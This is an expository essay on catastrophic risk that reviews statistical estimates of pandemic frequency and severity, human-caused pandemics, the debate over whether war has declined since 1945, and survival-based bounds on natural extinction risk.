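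The curve describes how bad an epidemic is likely to be once it has started. To get a yearly risk, the researchers also needed the number of epidemics that start each year, which varied ninefold over the period. If each epidemic has a chance *h* of being at least as intense as 1918, and *n* epidemics start in a year, the chance of at least one that intense is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

The published values imply that *h* is about 0.35%. The yearly risk is therefore about 0.5% with three new epidemics every two years, and about 0.12% with one every three years. Marani and colleagues averaged the yearly risk of an epidemic as intense as 1918 over successive 20-year windows and found that it has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%. It was about 0.55%, or once in 181 years, at the time of the 1918 influenza, and is now about 0.11%, or once in 879 years.

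These figures are corrected from the range of 0.27% to 1.9% and the rate of one such epidemic every 400 years that Marani and colleagues originally reported, which many summaries still repeat. According to the 2023 correction notice that Likelier quotes, the code had mistakenly added together the epidemics of two successive years. The correction also lowered a much-cited lifetime risk from 38% to 17%. This is the chance, over 100 years, of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, roughly how intense COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and contact tracing. The corrected paper's opening summary still gives 38% and describes it as the chance of a pandemic similar to COVID-19.

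The fivefold fall in risk since 1918 comes entirely from fewer recorded epidemics per year, because Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of epidemic intensities never changed. The fall is therefore not evidence that epidemics have become milder.

They also left out every epidemic that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, to see how diseases behave without medical intervention. Because it is often hard to tell what ended an epidemic worldwide, they excluded everything after 1945 from the curve. They also excluded epidemics still in progress, which removed HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. The estimate for today therefore combines the number of epidemics in 2000–2019 with the severity of epidemics before modern medicine. It probably overstates the danger from a pathogen that doctors can treat, but it may be about right for a new one that no drug or vaccine works against.

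More than a century has passed without a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, but this is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. If the risk had stayed at 0.55% a year, the chance of getting through 105 years without another such epidemic would be about 56%, compared with 89% at today's estimate of 0.11%.

A global catastrophe would have to be worse than the 1918 flu. To kill 10% of humanity in five years, an epidemic would need an intensity of 20 deaths per 1,000 people per year for all five years. Extending the fitted curve that far gives an epidemic of at least this intensity roughly once in 2,000 years, though some of those epidemics would last less than five years. This estimate depends on the curve's shape in a range with almost no data.

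### A dispute about the tail

Cirillo and Taleb argue that the distribution of epidemic death tolls has an extremely heavy tail. In their list, the median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the mean death toll was 4.9 million because a few epidemics dominate the total. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths. If death tolls had a finite mean, the largest epidemic's share of the total should shrink towards zero as the list grows. Cirillo and Taleb found that it did not, and concluded that the data look as if they came from a distribution with an infinite mean.

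No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the death tolls so that the curve could run to infinity while the real toll stopped at the world's population. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated an average toll of 20.1 million, compared with a simple average of 13.9 million in the recorded data. On this view, even an accurate record would make the danger look smaller than it is, because the rare events that matter most have usually not happened yet.

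To test how much errors in the record matter, they varied each death toll by up to 20% and, in a separate test, dropped up to seven events at random. The tail stayed extremely heavy in both tests.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits at least as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. Its tail is heavy but eventually thins out faster than any power law. Corral also ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on artificial log-normal data. With only 72 events, the results looked just like those from the real epidemics, including the largest event's persistently high share of the total.

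One of Corral's checks counts against a pure power law. If the tail followed one, the estimated exponent should stay roughly constant as Corral drops the smaller epidemics. Instead, it rises from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and passes 1 for the very largest. Log-normal data show the same drift. But a power law adequately describes the 21 largest epidemics alone, so we cannot tell from these data whether the tail follows one.

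The choice between Corral's two fitted curves matters mainly for epidemics larger than any in the past. The next table applies both curves to an epidemic that has already killed a million people, as 18 of the 72 epidemics did.

| Chance that the toll reaches at least | Power law | Log-normal | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 45% | 33% | 6 of 18 |
| 137.5 million (the Black Death) | 18% | 6% | 1 of 18 |
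| 800 million (10% of humanity today) | 10% | 1.5% | none |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 4.5% | 0.2% | none |

The two curves are close at 10 million deaths but differ by a factor of nearly seven at 800 million, and observations can't show which is right. The last row shows why Cirillo and Taleb needed a cap, although it would barely change the row above.

When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral used the curves to estimate its expected final toll. The power law gave an infinite toll and the log-normal gave about 109 million, which Corral thought too high. The simple average of the 18 past epidemics was 21 million, much closer to the actual toll. One pandemic is not enough to tell which method is best, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on what is assumed about the tail.

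There is a theoretical reason to expect a power law. An epidemic dies out quickly if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and spreads through much of the population if that number is well above one. When the number is exactly one, outbreak sizes follow a power law. Corral points out that societies tend to push epidemics towards this point, because people take precautions when deaths rise and relax when they fall. He therefore considers a power law plausible, though not proven.

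The list of epidemics is a bigger problem than the choice of curve. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 from 2008 onwards. Corral found that it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Dropping entries at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, cannot correct for these omissions, because the missing epidemics are mostly the smaller and older ones. Leaving out small epidemics overstates the chance that any given outbreak becomes a huge one.

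### Medicine against travel

The changes that have made pandemics less dangerous act at different stages from those that have made them more dangerous. Contact with wild animals and livestock affects how often new diseases reach people. Crowding and air travel affect how many of those outbreaks spread across the world before anyone can contain them. Surveillance works against both if it finds the outbreak early enough. Vaccines and treatment mostly reduce deaths once a pandemic is under way. In 1918, many victims died of bacterial pneumonia after influenza had weakened them, and antibiotics would have saved some of them. Vaccination against COVID-19 began less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but more than a million people had already died.

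Pandemics could become more frequent while a typical one kills a smaller share of those infected. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000. If the rate tripled, which they consider consistent with that evidence, the interval between epidemics like the 1918 flu would fall from 879 years to 292. This is only a scenario, because the evidence mostly concerns small outbreaks, and great epidemics may not increase in proportion to them.

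Estimates for another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 are higher, and they disagree:

- Marani and colleagues' corrected figure is once in 129 years, or about 0.8% a year.
- Sharma et al., in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, give 2–3% a year, and consider this probably too low because it covers only some pathogens.
- The forecasting company Airfinity estimated a 27.5% chance by 2033, as Fortune (2023) reported, which works out at about 3.2% a year. It cited climate change, travel and population growth.

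The Center for Global Development puts the chance at about even over 25 years, which is also between 2% and 3% a year. This is not independent confirmation, because the Center published the simulations behind the second figure. These estimates differ from the first partly because Marani and colleagues counted past epidemics, while the simulations model how a disease might jump from animals and spread. The definitions of "COVID scale" also differ. Marani and colleagues used reported deaths per year. If they had used excess deaths, COVID-19's measured intensity would have been at least twice as high, and they would have estimated a repeat to be even rarer.

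Averages are even less stable. The Center estimates that respiratory epidemics will kill about 2.5 million people a year on average, although most years will be far below that. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a critique from April 2025, objects to a similar figure of 3.3 million, which Bernstein and colleagues based on outbreaks since 1918. The 1918 influenza, which struck before antibiotics existed, makes that average almost ten times as high as it would be otherwise. The objection is fair, but removing 1918 would also be a mistake, because when a distribution has a heavy tail, the worst events account for most of the long-run average.

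Newer assessments have not narrowed the range much. Likelier's page, reviewed in May 2026, gives about 0.75% a year, but this largely repeats Marani and colleagues' corrected estimate. According to *WHO-linked report warns world more at risk of pandemic now than before COVID*, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which tracks readiness for health crises, concluded the same month that the world was more vulnerable than before COVID-19 despite better vaccines and diagnostics. The conclusion as reported there includes no probability.

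### Past survival as a guide

Some analysts argue that natural pandemics extreme enough to threaten civilisation must be very rare, because history contains almost none, and conclude that artificial pathogens deserve most of the attention. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the historical record leaves the natural risk much more uncertain than this, for two reasons.

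The first is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Any species that studies its own history will find that it has survived so far, even if extinction was likely. This bias is strongest for extinction. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would leave plenty of people to write about it, so the selection effect does little to explain why such plagues are rare in the record.

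Manheim's other reason is that the risk itself changes over time, and this applies to smaller catastrophes too. For most of history, a disease that broke out in Asia could not reach the Americas, so even one that could kill half the people it reached would have spared whole continents. Today such a disease could arrive by plane within a day, and the survival-based method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues does not capture this added danger.

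Past death tolls may also overstate the danger from familiar diseases today, because some of the worst epidemics since 1500 struck populations that had never been exposed to the disease. Smallpox, for example, killed between 5 and 8 million people in Mexico in 1520, and no comparably large population is isolated today. Those tolls are more relevant to a new pathogen, against which everyone would start without immunity. Manheim's argument therefore widens the range of reasonable estimates in both directions. It weakens confident claims that natural pandemics are no more dangerous than they used to be, but it does not show that they are more dangerous.

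### Pandemics that people start

Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, caught it after the disease had disappeared from nature. She was a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, and worked above a laboratory that kept the virus. She died in 1978, in an outbreak of two cases.

Human activity probably caused a pandemic in 1977, when an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union two decades after related viruses had disappeared from the human population. Influenza viruses normally mutate quickly as they spread, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950. It most likely came from a frozen sample, through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. It mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to the earlier strains, and by one estimate it killed about 700,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb do not include it in their list.

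Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated how often research on dangerous pathogens might start a pandemic. They started from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in such research in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious as accidents, Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind. This gave a range of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The top of the range is about equal to Marani and colleagues' estimate for another COVID-19, and the bottom is about a fiftieth of it.

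Some expert estimates fall outside even that fiftyfold range. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who has done experiments of this kind on influenza, argued in 2015 that estimates based on past accidents ignore the precautions at the laboratories concerned. He calculated that a laboratory has less than one chance in 300 billion of starting a pandemic in a year. That figure is believable only if the safeguards fail independently and the list of possible failures is complete. The accident record is a crude guide to the risk at a modern high-security laboratory, but it includes mistakes that nobody had anticipated.

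No known deliberate release has started a pandemic. The anthrax letters in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and anthrax barely spreads from person to person. The danger lies in the pathogens people may become able to build. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, participants at a 2008 conference gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100, twice the chance they gave for a natural one.

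The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. Many virologists think the virus jumped to people from animals on sale at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect an accident at one of the city's laboratories. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data the group had requested.

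If natural risk means harm from events that people did not set off, the classification of most recent pandemic deaths depends on the origin of COVID-19. The influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009 killed about 4 million people in total, and COVID-19 killed about 18 million. Assuming that people caused the 1977 pandemic, the human-caused share of these 22 million deaths is about 3% if COVID-19 came from an animal and about 85% if it came from a laboratory.

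## Has war declined, or has the world been lucky since 1945?

Deaths in fighting are easier to classify than deaths from famines or pandemics, because people clearly cause them. If war has become less deadly, part of the human-caused risk has fallen along with the natural risks. Researchers agree that fighting has killed far fewer people since 1945 than in the decades before. They disagree about whether this reflects a lasting change or a run of luck that another world war could end.

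### What counts as a war death

Most long-run datasets count battle deaths, meaning people killed directly in fighting. Military deaths are easier to count reliably than other war deaths, but they can be a tiny part of the toll, and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China is an extreme case. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports a usual estimate of about 20 million total deaths, with some estimates reaching 70 million. The Correlates of War, the dataset most researchers use, lists about 111,000 battle deaths, and only for the later phase of the rebellion. Most of the deaths it leaves out were from hunger, disease or massacres.

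Counts of battle deaths leave out soldiers who died of disease, so they probably understate the decline of war. Until the Second World War, infectious disease killed more American servicemen than the enemy did in every war the country fought, according to *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel. Deaths from disease have since become much rarer.

But better medicine also lowers the count of battle deaths. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that surgeons now save many soldiers who would once have died, so battle deaths can fall even when the fighting is just as fierce. Suppose that 100,000 soldiers are seriously wounded in each of two wars, and that one in four dies in the earlier war but only one in ten in the later one. Battle deaths drop from 25,000 to 10,000 with no change in how readily states fight. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving the wounded is part of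 the decline and doesn't undermine it. That is a good reply if we want to know how many people war kills, but not if we want to know how warlike states are.

The standard source for recent years is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). It tracks conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, whereas the Correlates of War requires 1,000 before it lists a war. In 2025 the UCDP recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most in its data, which go back to 1946. Eight of these were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. They included the Russia-Ukraine and Iran-Israel wars and the fighting between India and Pakistan.

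About 244,600 people died in organised violence that year. The rate in the table is this total divided by a world population of 8.2 billion. The figure for conflicts involving a state is the total minus the other two categories.

| Type of violence in 2025 | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts involving a state | 153,600 | 1.9 |
| One-sided attacks on civilians | 76,500 | 0.9 |
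| Conflicts between non-state groups, such as drug cartels | 14,500 | 0.2 |
| Total | 244,600 | 3.0 |

The war between Russia and Ukraine caused 94,700 of these deaths. Attacks on civilians killed more than five times as many people as in 2024, mainly because of massacres around El Fasher in Sudan. A dataset restricted to battle deaths would not show this increase.

Accounts of how 2025 ranks differ mostly because they start the comparison in different years. Uppsala University calls it the second bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Because 1994 itself was much bloodier, 2025 ranks third at best in Uppsala's full series on organised violence, which begins in 1989. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, uses the same data but gives a slightly higher total of more than 255,000 deaths, and says only that 2025 was one of the most violent years since the Cold War.

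War was still far less deadly in 2025 than during the world wars. The Second World War caused 781 battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's people. Over six years, that is about 130 a year, roughly 70 times the 2025 rate for conflicts involving a state. Even the Second World War killed less than 1% of humanity in battle and about 3% in all, so the modern record contains no war on the scale of a global catastrophe.

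### Pinker, Braumoeller and the question of population

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that violence of almost every kind has become rarer, and credited much of this to the modern state, commerce and a more cosmopolitan outlook. His argument about war rests mainly on the "Long Peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the decades after 1945 in which the great powers avoided all-out war, and on the further drop in violence after the Cold War. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett had already found in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (2006) that a person's risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. An earlier study had found a flat risk, but they showed that it had combined incomparable death figures from different types of war.

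According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that the apparent decline of war is a statistical anomaly. He did not dispute that battle deaths had fallen, but when he compared the sizes of wars before and after 1945, he could not show that they followed different patterns. If the largest wars are rare anyway, several decades without one are weak evidence that war has declined.

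Braumoeller also objected to how others measure the frequency of war. In his view, as explained in a handout by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, the right measure is how often states that could fight each other actually do. The choice matters because the number of states has grown. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, so if the number of wars stayed the same, the rate per pair would fall by 94%. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, rejects dividing by all pairs because the growing number of pairs produces a downward trend even when the number of wars is constant. Braumoeller's measure is less affected because it excludes the many pairs, such as Bolivia and Laos, that have no realistic way to fight.

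Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Pinker does, because the result approximates the chance that an average person dies in a war. Clauset objects that this treats everyone on Earth as contributing equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Population has grown so fast over the past 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw sizes of wars between 1816 and 2007, and finds one only after dividing by population.

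Raw deaths and deaths per person are both legitimate measures of war. If wars had killed the same number of people every decade since 1940, population growth alone would have cut each person's risk by about 70%. Raw deaths are therefore also needed to judge whether diplomacy or democracy has restrained states. Deaths per person are the more relevant measure of harm for global catastrophes, which are defined by the share of humanity they kill. But a decline caused only by population growth gives no reason to think that the next great war will be smaller.

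### Richardson's law

The statistical side of the debate goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who collected data on "deadly quarrels" of every size, from murders to world wars. He found that new wars broke out at random, with the same chance each year, and that their sizes followed a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern that some researchers also see in epidemics.

In a power law, the frequency of wars that kill *x* people is proportional to

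x^(−α),

where α is a constant that determines how quickly large wars become rarer. Clauset fitted this formula to the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and obtained an α of 1.53 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The chance that a war at least as large as some given size turns out at least *k* times larger is then k^(−0.53). About 69% of wars that reach any size in this range go on to reach double that size, and about 30% reach ten times it. This tail is even heavier than the one that Marani and colleagues fitted to epidemics.

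Everyday experience is a poor guide to such a pattern. Clauset imagines an America where the average height is still 1.7 metres but heights follow a power law. Some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A visitor measuring people one at a time would see a long run of tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out. The death tolls of wars are similarly uneven. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many.

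Richardson thought the ups and downs in the record of wars might be random, though he also saw some sign that humanity had become less warlike since 1829. His model implied that wars should become more frequent as population grew, but the data showed a slight decrease.

### Testing the no-change hypothesis

The modern tests start from a no-change hypothesis, the claim that wars before and after some date come from the same process. Researchers then calculate a p-value, the chance that this process would produce a record at least as peaceful as the real one. By convention, they reject the hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%.

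Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb revived the debate in 2016 with a list of 565 wars fought between Boudica's revolt against the Romans and 2015. They found no evidence that the timing or sizes of wars had changed. Other researchers have not been able to check the list because Cirillo and Taleb did not publish it and declined to share it.

Their test had another weakness, which would remain even if the data were public. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat pointed out that Cirillo and Taleb never directly compared the years before the end of the Second World War with the years after. Without that comparison, a long stable history can hide a recent change. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time for 500 flips and then, after some damage, only 30% of the time for the last 65. The expected total is about 270 heads in 565 flips. A fair coin would produce that few or fewer about 16%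 of the time, so the total would give little reason to suspect the coin. But the last 65 flips alone would contain about 20 heads, and a fair coin would produce that few or fewer only about once in 1,000 tries.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, published a more transparent test in 2018. He used the 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War dataset and defined large wars as the top quarter by battle deaths, those with at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years.

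To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated many histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed. He kept the real starting year of each war but drew its size at random from the 95 real sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five large wars or fewer, so a quiet period like the recent one is unremarkable. About 11% contained a violent period like 1914 to 1939. The 62% includes quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years, so the chance that the years after 1940 in particular would be that quiet must be lower.

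If the risk of war has not changed, the model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in any 100-year period. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes the original study's estimate that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation. The war in Ukraine does not break the pattern by itself, since the quiet period already included a large war about every 13 years. It does count as a large war, as deaths in 2025 alone were more than three times the threshold for one.

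Spagat and the economist Stijn van Weezel then changed the test by dividing deaths by world population, including civil wars as well as wars between states, and trying 1950 as well as 1945 as the dividing line. They preferred the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch's list of 574 wars to the Correlates of War, although that choice made little difference.

Their calculation for the largest wars is simple enough to do by hand. Of the 362 wars in the list that began by 1945, one reached the size of the Second World War. Under the no-change hypothesis, each later war therefore has a 1-in-362 chance of being that large. If the sizes of wars are independent of each other, the chance that none of the next 212 wars reaches that size is

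(1 − 1/362)^212 = 0.56.

An unchanged world would more likely than not have avoided another war of that size. Two of the 362 wars were at least as large as the First World War relative to population, and an unchanged world would have had a 31% chance of avoiding another that large. For wars at least as large as the American Civil War, the third largest, the chance is 17%. These results all lean towards a decline, but none is close to the 5% threshold.

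The result depends heavily on the dividing line. The next largest war on the list is the final phase of the Chinese Civil War, which began in 1946. If the line is at 1945, this war counts as postwar, and the p-value for wars of its size rises to 0.47. Moving the line to 1950 puts both this war and the Korean War in the violent period, so the eight largest wars relative to population all come before the line. Using 1950, Spagat and van Weezel rejected the no-change hypothesis for a wide range of war sizes, sometimes at the 1% level. But they could do so only when they adjusted deaths for population, and including civil wars helped mainly by enlarging the sample. Choosing a date just after two very large wars also makes rejection easier, so the finding needs support from methods that do not choose the date by hand.

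### Why failing to reject is not proof

Clauset's test cannot establish that war has not declined, though its result is often taken to mean that. The University of Colorado Boulder quotes him as saying that the rules that generate war do not appear to have changed. Suppose that in 1945 a secret treaty had made wars as large as the Second World War impossible. The next 212 wars would have looked the same as they did, and the p-value would still be 0.56. For it to fall below 0.05, the world would need to go through about 1,080 wars after 1945 without one that large. At the pace since 1945, that would take until about 2260, so the test would not detect even a complete end to wars of this size for more than three centuries.

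Comparing the two hypotheses gives a less absolute reading of the same number. The quiet record was certain if such wars had become impossible and 56% likely if nothing had changed. Someone who initially thought the two equally plausible should now give the first a probability of about 64%. This is weak evidence for a decline. Such evidence grows gradually, with no sudden change when a p-value crosses 5%. For wars as large as the First World War, the p-value is 0.31 today and would be about 0.10 after another 212 wars without one.

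Small samples also make changes in less extreme wars hard to detect. Spagat and colleagues calculated that their tests had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% drop after 1950 in the frequency of wars above the median size. The tests would probably miss a drop of 10% or 20% even if every war were counted. Clauset acknowledges in the 2019 chapter that the test cannot rule out a change, and argues only that any change cannot have been dramatic. That conclusion is more defensible, although even a dramatic change in the frequency of the very largest wars would be undetectable.

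Clauset also finds the apparent stability puzzling, because population, the number of states, trade and weapons have all changed enormously since 1823. One possible explanation is that Europe became more peaceful while conflicts became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and these changes happened to cancel out, leaving the global pattern constant. If so, nothing guarantees that they will keep cancelling out.

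### Letting the data choose the date

Fagan and colleagues searched the whole record for breaks instead of choosing a date themselves. Their method divides the series of wars into periods in different ways. It scores each division by adding up how poorly the wars within each period fit together, plus a penalty for every cut, and picks the division with the lowest total. Without the penalty, cutting the series everywhere would give the lowest total. They tested two versions with different penalties on artificial data, and one reported many breaks when there were none. On the real data, they therefore put most trust in the breaks that both versions found.

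The clearest breaks were around 1910 and 1950, with possible further ones in the 1830s and in 1994. The breaks on either side of the world wars appeared in raw deaths as well as deaths per person, so population growth cannot fully explain them. As a check, the method found no break in wars between non-state groups. The results fit Pinker's view that war became less deadly after the middle of the twentieth century. They also fit the less comforting view that 1910 to 1950 was exceptionally violent and the world has since returned to a more normal level of violence.

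*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used a different method on the same 95 wars between states that Clauset had studied. It allowed for a single break and modelled wars of every size, whereas Clauset had concentrated on large ones. The most likely date for the break was 1950, but 1939 and 1965 were also plausible. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the periods clearly differed, although the date of the change was unclear. Because the model covers wars of every size, much of its evidence comes from ordinary wars, and a drop in the typical war's death toll does not rule out an exceptionally deadly one.

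Later work has combined battle deaths with other data, which makes the dates of change look more certain but requires stronger assumptions. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) added how often the word "anti-war" appears in millions of digitised books, which moved the best estimate of the date from 1950 to 1965. This works only if attitudes and battle deaths changed at the same time, which Cunen and Hjort call a strong assumption. Attitudes could easily have changed years before or after battle deaths did.

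Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, went further and built the expected dates into the search. Their method penalises every break and adds a further penalty that shrinks towards zero near dates the researcher has chosen in advance, here 1914 and 1939. It found breaks in 1913 and 1946, while the ordinary version also reported several others. The agreement with Fagan and colleagues is partly a product of the method, which favours breaks near the world wars over breaks elsewhere. The data did, however, shift the second break to seven years after the chosen date, just after the war.

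### A wider list of wars

All of these studies rely on the Correlates of War list of wars between states, which leaves out much of the nineteenth century's warfare. For the years before 1920, it includes only wars in which both sides were recognized by Britain or France. Spagat and colleagues point out that it therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies conquered much of both. The list also starts too late to include the Napoleonic Wars. These gaps make the past look more peaceful than it was and so hide any decline.

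Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 that killed at least 500 soldiers each, including wars in which one side was not a recognised state. Up to 1950, about 1.34 such wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, a count that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. There were 28 wars above the median size of about 4,200 deaths, compared with about 40 expected at the earlier rate. This drop is also hard to explain by chance, with a p-value a little above 3%.

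The evidence gets much weaker for great wars. By the lower estimates in Project Mars, 14 wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers: three before 1900, seven from 1900 to 1950 and four since. How surprising the count of four is depends on which period it is compared with.

| Period used to set the expected rate | Wars above 100,000 expected in 1951–2011 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | 1.8 | 4 |
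| 1900–1950 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 1800–1950 | 4.0 | 4 |

Wars of this size are about as frequent now as they were over the whole period before 1951. They are about half as frequent as in the age of the world wars and about twice as frequent as in the nineteenth century. Adjusting for population strengthens the case for decline. With that adjustment, Spagat and colleagues find fairly good evidence of a slowdown even for wars equivalent to about 800,000 battle deaths today, though that is still about a thousandth of the death toll of a global catastrophe.

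Conventional wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, and an average person's risk of dying in one has probably fallen. There have been too few world wars to tell whether the chance of another has also fallen.

### How small wars become great ones

The tests so far treat each war as if its final size were fixed when it began. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined how wars reach that size. A war can become large because the fighting starts out intense, intensifies later, or lasts a long time. Duration explained little. A rebellion in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the last four years of the Chinese Civil War killed more than a million.

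The researchers took yearly battle deaths for conflicts between 1946 and 2008 and divided each year's deaths by those of the year before, so a result of 2 means that deaths doubled and 0.5 means that they halved. In civil wars, the number did not change in 44% of cases, partly because the data often spread a conflict's total evenly over several years. Otherwise, increases were about as common as decreases of the same proportion. In each further year of fighting, there was about a 10% chance that deaths would roughly double and a 1% chance that they would rise tenfold or more.

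Next, they simulated wars by combining realistic starting sizes, durations and yearly changes. Without escalation, the simulations produced too few civil wars of intermediate size and no interstate wars as large as the real ones. Adding escalation made the results closely match the historical pattern. Repeated multiplication can therefore generate Richardson's law even if great wars have no special causes.

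Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, perhaps because a single country runs short of fighters and money. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, which can conscript more soldiers, raise taxes and draw in allies. In 1914, alliances turned a crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a war across much of Europe within weeks. If nothing inherently limits how far wars between states can escalate, their current death tolls understate the danger from their growing number. If the 1% figure applies equally and independently to the eight such conflicts of 2025, and all of them continue, there is about an 8% chance that at least one will become ten times as deadly within a year.

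The evidence on wars between states is thin, however. Only 18 such wars in the yearly data lasted more than a year. To reproduce the sizes of wars since 1823, the researchers had to start simulated wars between states at 20 times the size of civil wars and let them escalate twice as often. They also assumed from the outset that large wars between states do not calm down. The close fit shows that this account is possible, but other versions of the model also fit.

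### Fewer great wars, but a larger worst case

The standard explanation for why there has been no third world war is that nuclear weapons made one too dangerous to start. Gaddis was struck that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war despite decades of provocations, some of which would probably have led to war in an earlier age. The historical work that Spagat and colleagues review gives a central role to the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Before Korea, American planners had given little serious thought to limited war and assumed that a war in Europe would be unrestrained. When the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, many in Washington also believed it could win a nuclear war. During and after Korea, opinion moved towards coexistence, and both sides learned to keep confrontations limited, including the Cuban missile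 crisis of 1962.

This account fits a break around 1950 fairly well, but the battle-death data offer little independent support for it. Deterrence should mainly prevent wars between nuclear powers, which would be among the largest, but the statistical evidence is strongest for wars with a few thousand deaths, many of them between opponents without nuclear weapons. Decolonisation, United Nations peacekeeping and the end of the Cold War may also have reduced violence, and a list of wars cannot show how much each contributed.

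Nuclear weapons could have increased the overall danger from war even if they made great wars rarer. Pinker himself wrote that a war that kills 100 million people, or even a billion, is extremely unlikely but not "astronomically unlikely". Clauset's curve implies the same, although it was fitted almost entirely to conventional wars. If the curve held for much larger wars, about 39% of wars at least as large as the Second World War would reach 100 million deaths and 11% would reach a billion. These percentages should not be taken as forecasts, because the curve describes battle deaths and a nuclear war would mostly kill civilians.

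Wars can become rarer but deadlier, as an invented example shows. Without nuclear weapons, a great war breaks out every 50 years on average and kills 20 million people. With them, deterrence prevents four out of five of these wars, but a quarter of the rest turn nuclear and kill a billion people each.

| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great war per year | 2% | 0.4% |
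| Chance of 80 years without one | 20% | 73% |
| Average deaths per year over the very long run | 400,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Chance of a war that kills a billion people within a century | 0% | 9.5% |

Eighty years without a great war are more than three times as likely in the nuclear world, yet its wars kill more than twice as many people on average. Someone living there could correctly infer from the long peace that great wars had become rarer, but would be wrong to infer that war had become less dangerous. They could not discover this error from the history of battle deaths, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

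## How likely is nature to end humanity?

Forecasters have no past human extinctions to count, just as they have no past nuclear wars between great powers, but humanity has faced natural hazards for far longer than nuclear weapons. If asteroids, eruptions and diseases had been likely to wipe out humanity in any given 10,000 years, people would probably not still be here. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival to calculate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined. The limit includes causes that nobody has thought of, which a forecaster would miss by adding up the known hazards.

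### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

With a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that people with modern anatomy lived about 200,000 years ago. The chance of lasting that long would have been about 1 in 500 million at an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and 99.8% at a rate of 1 in 100 million a year.

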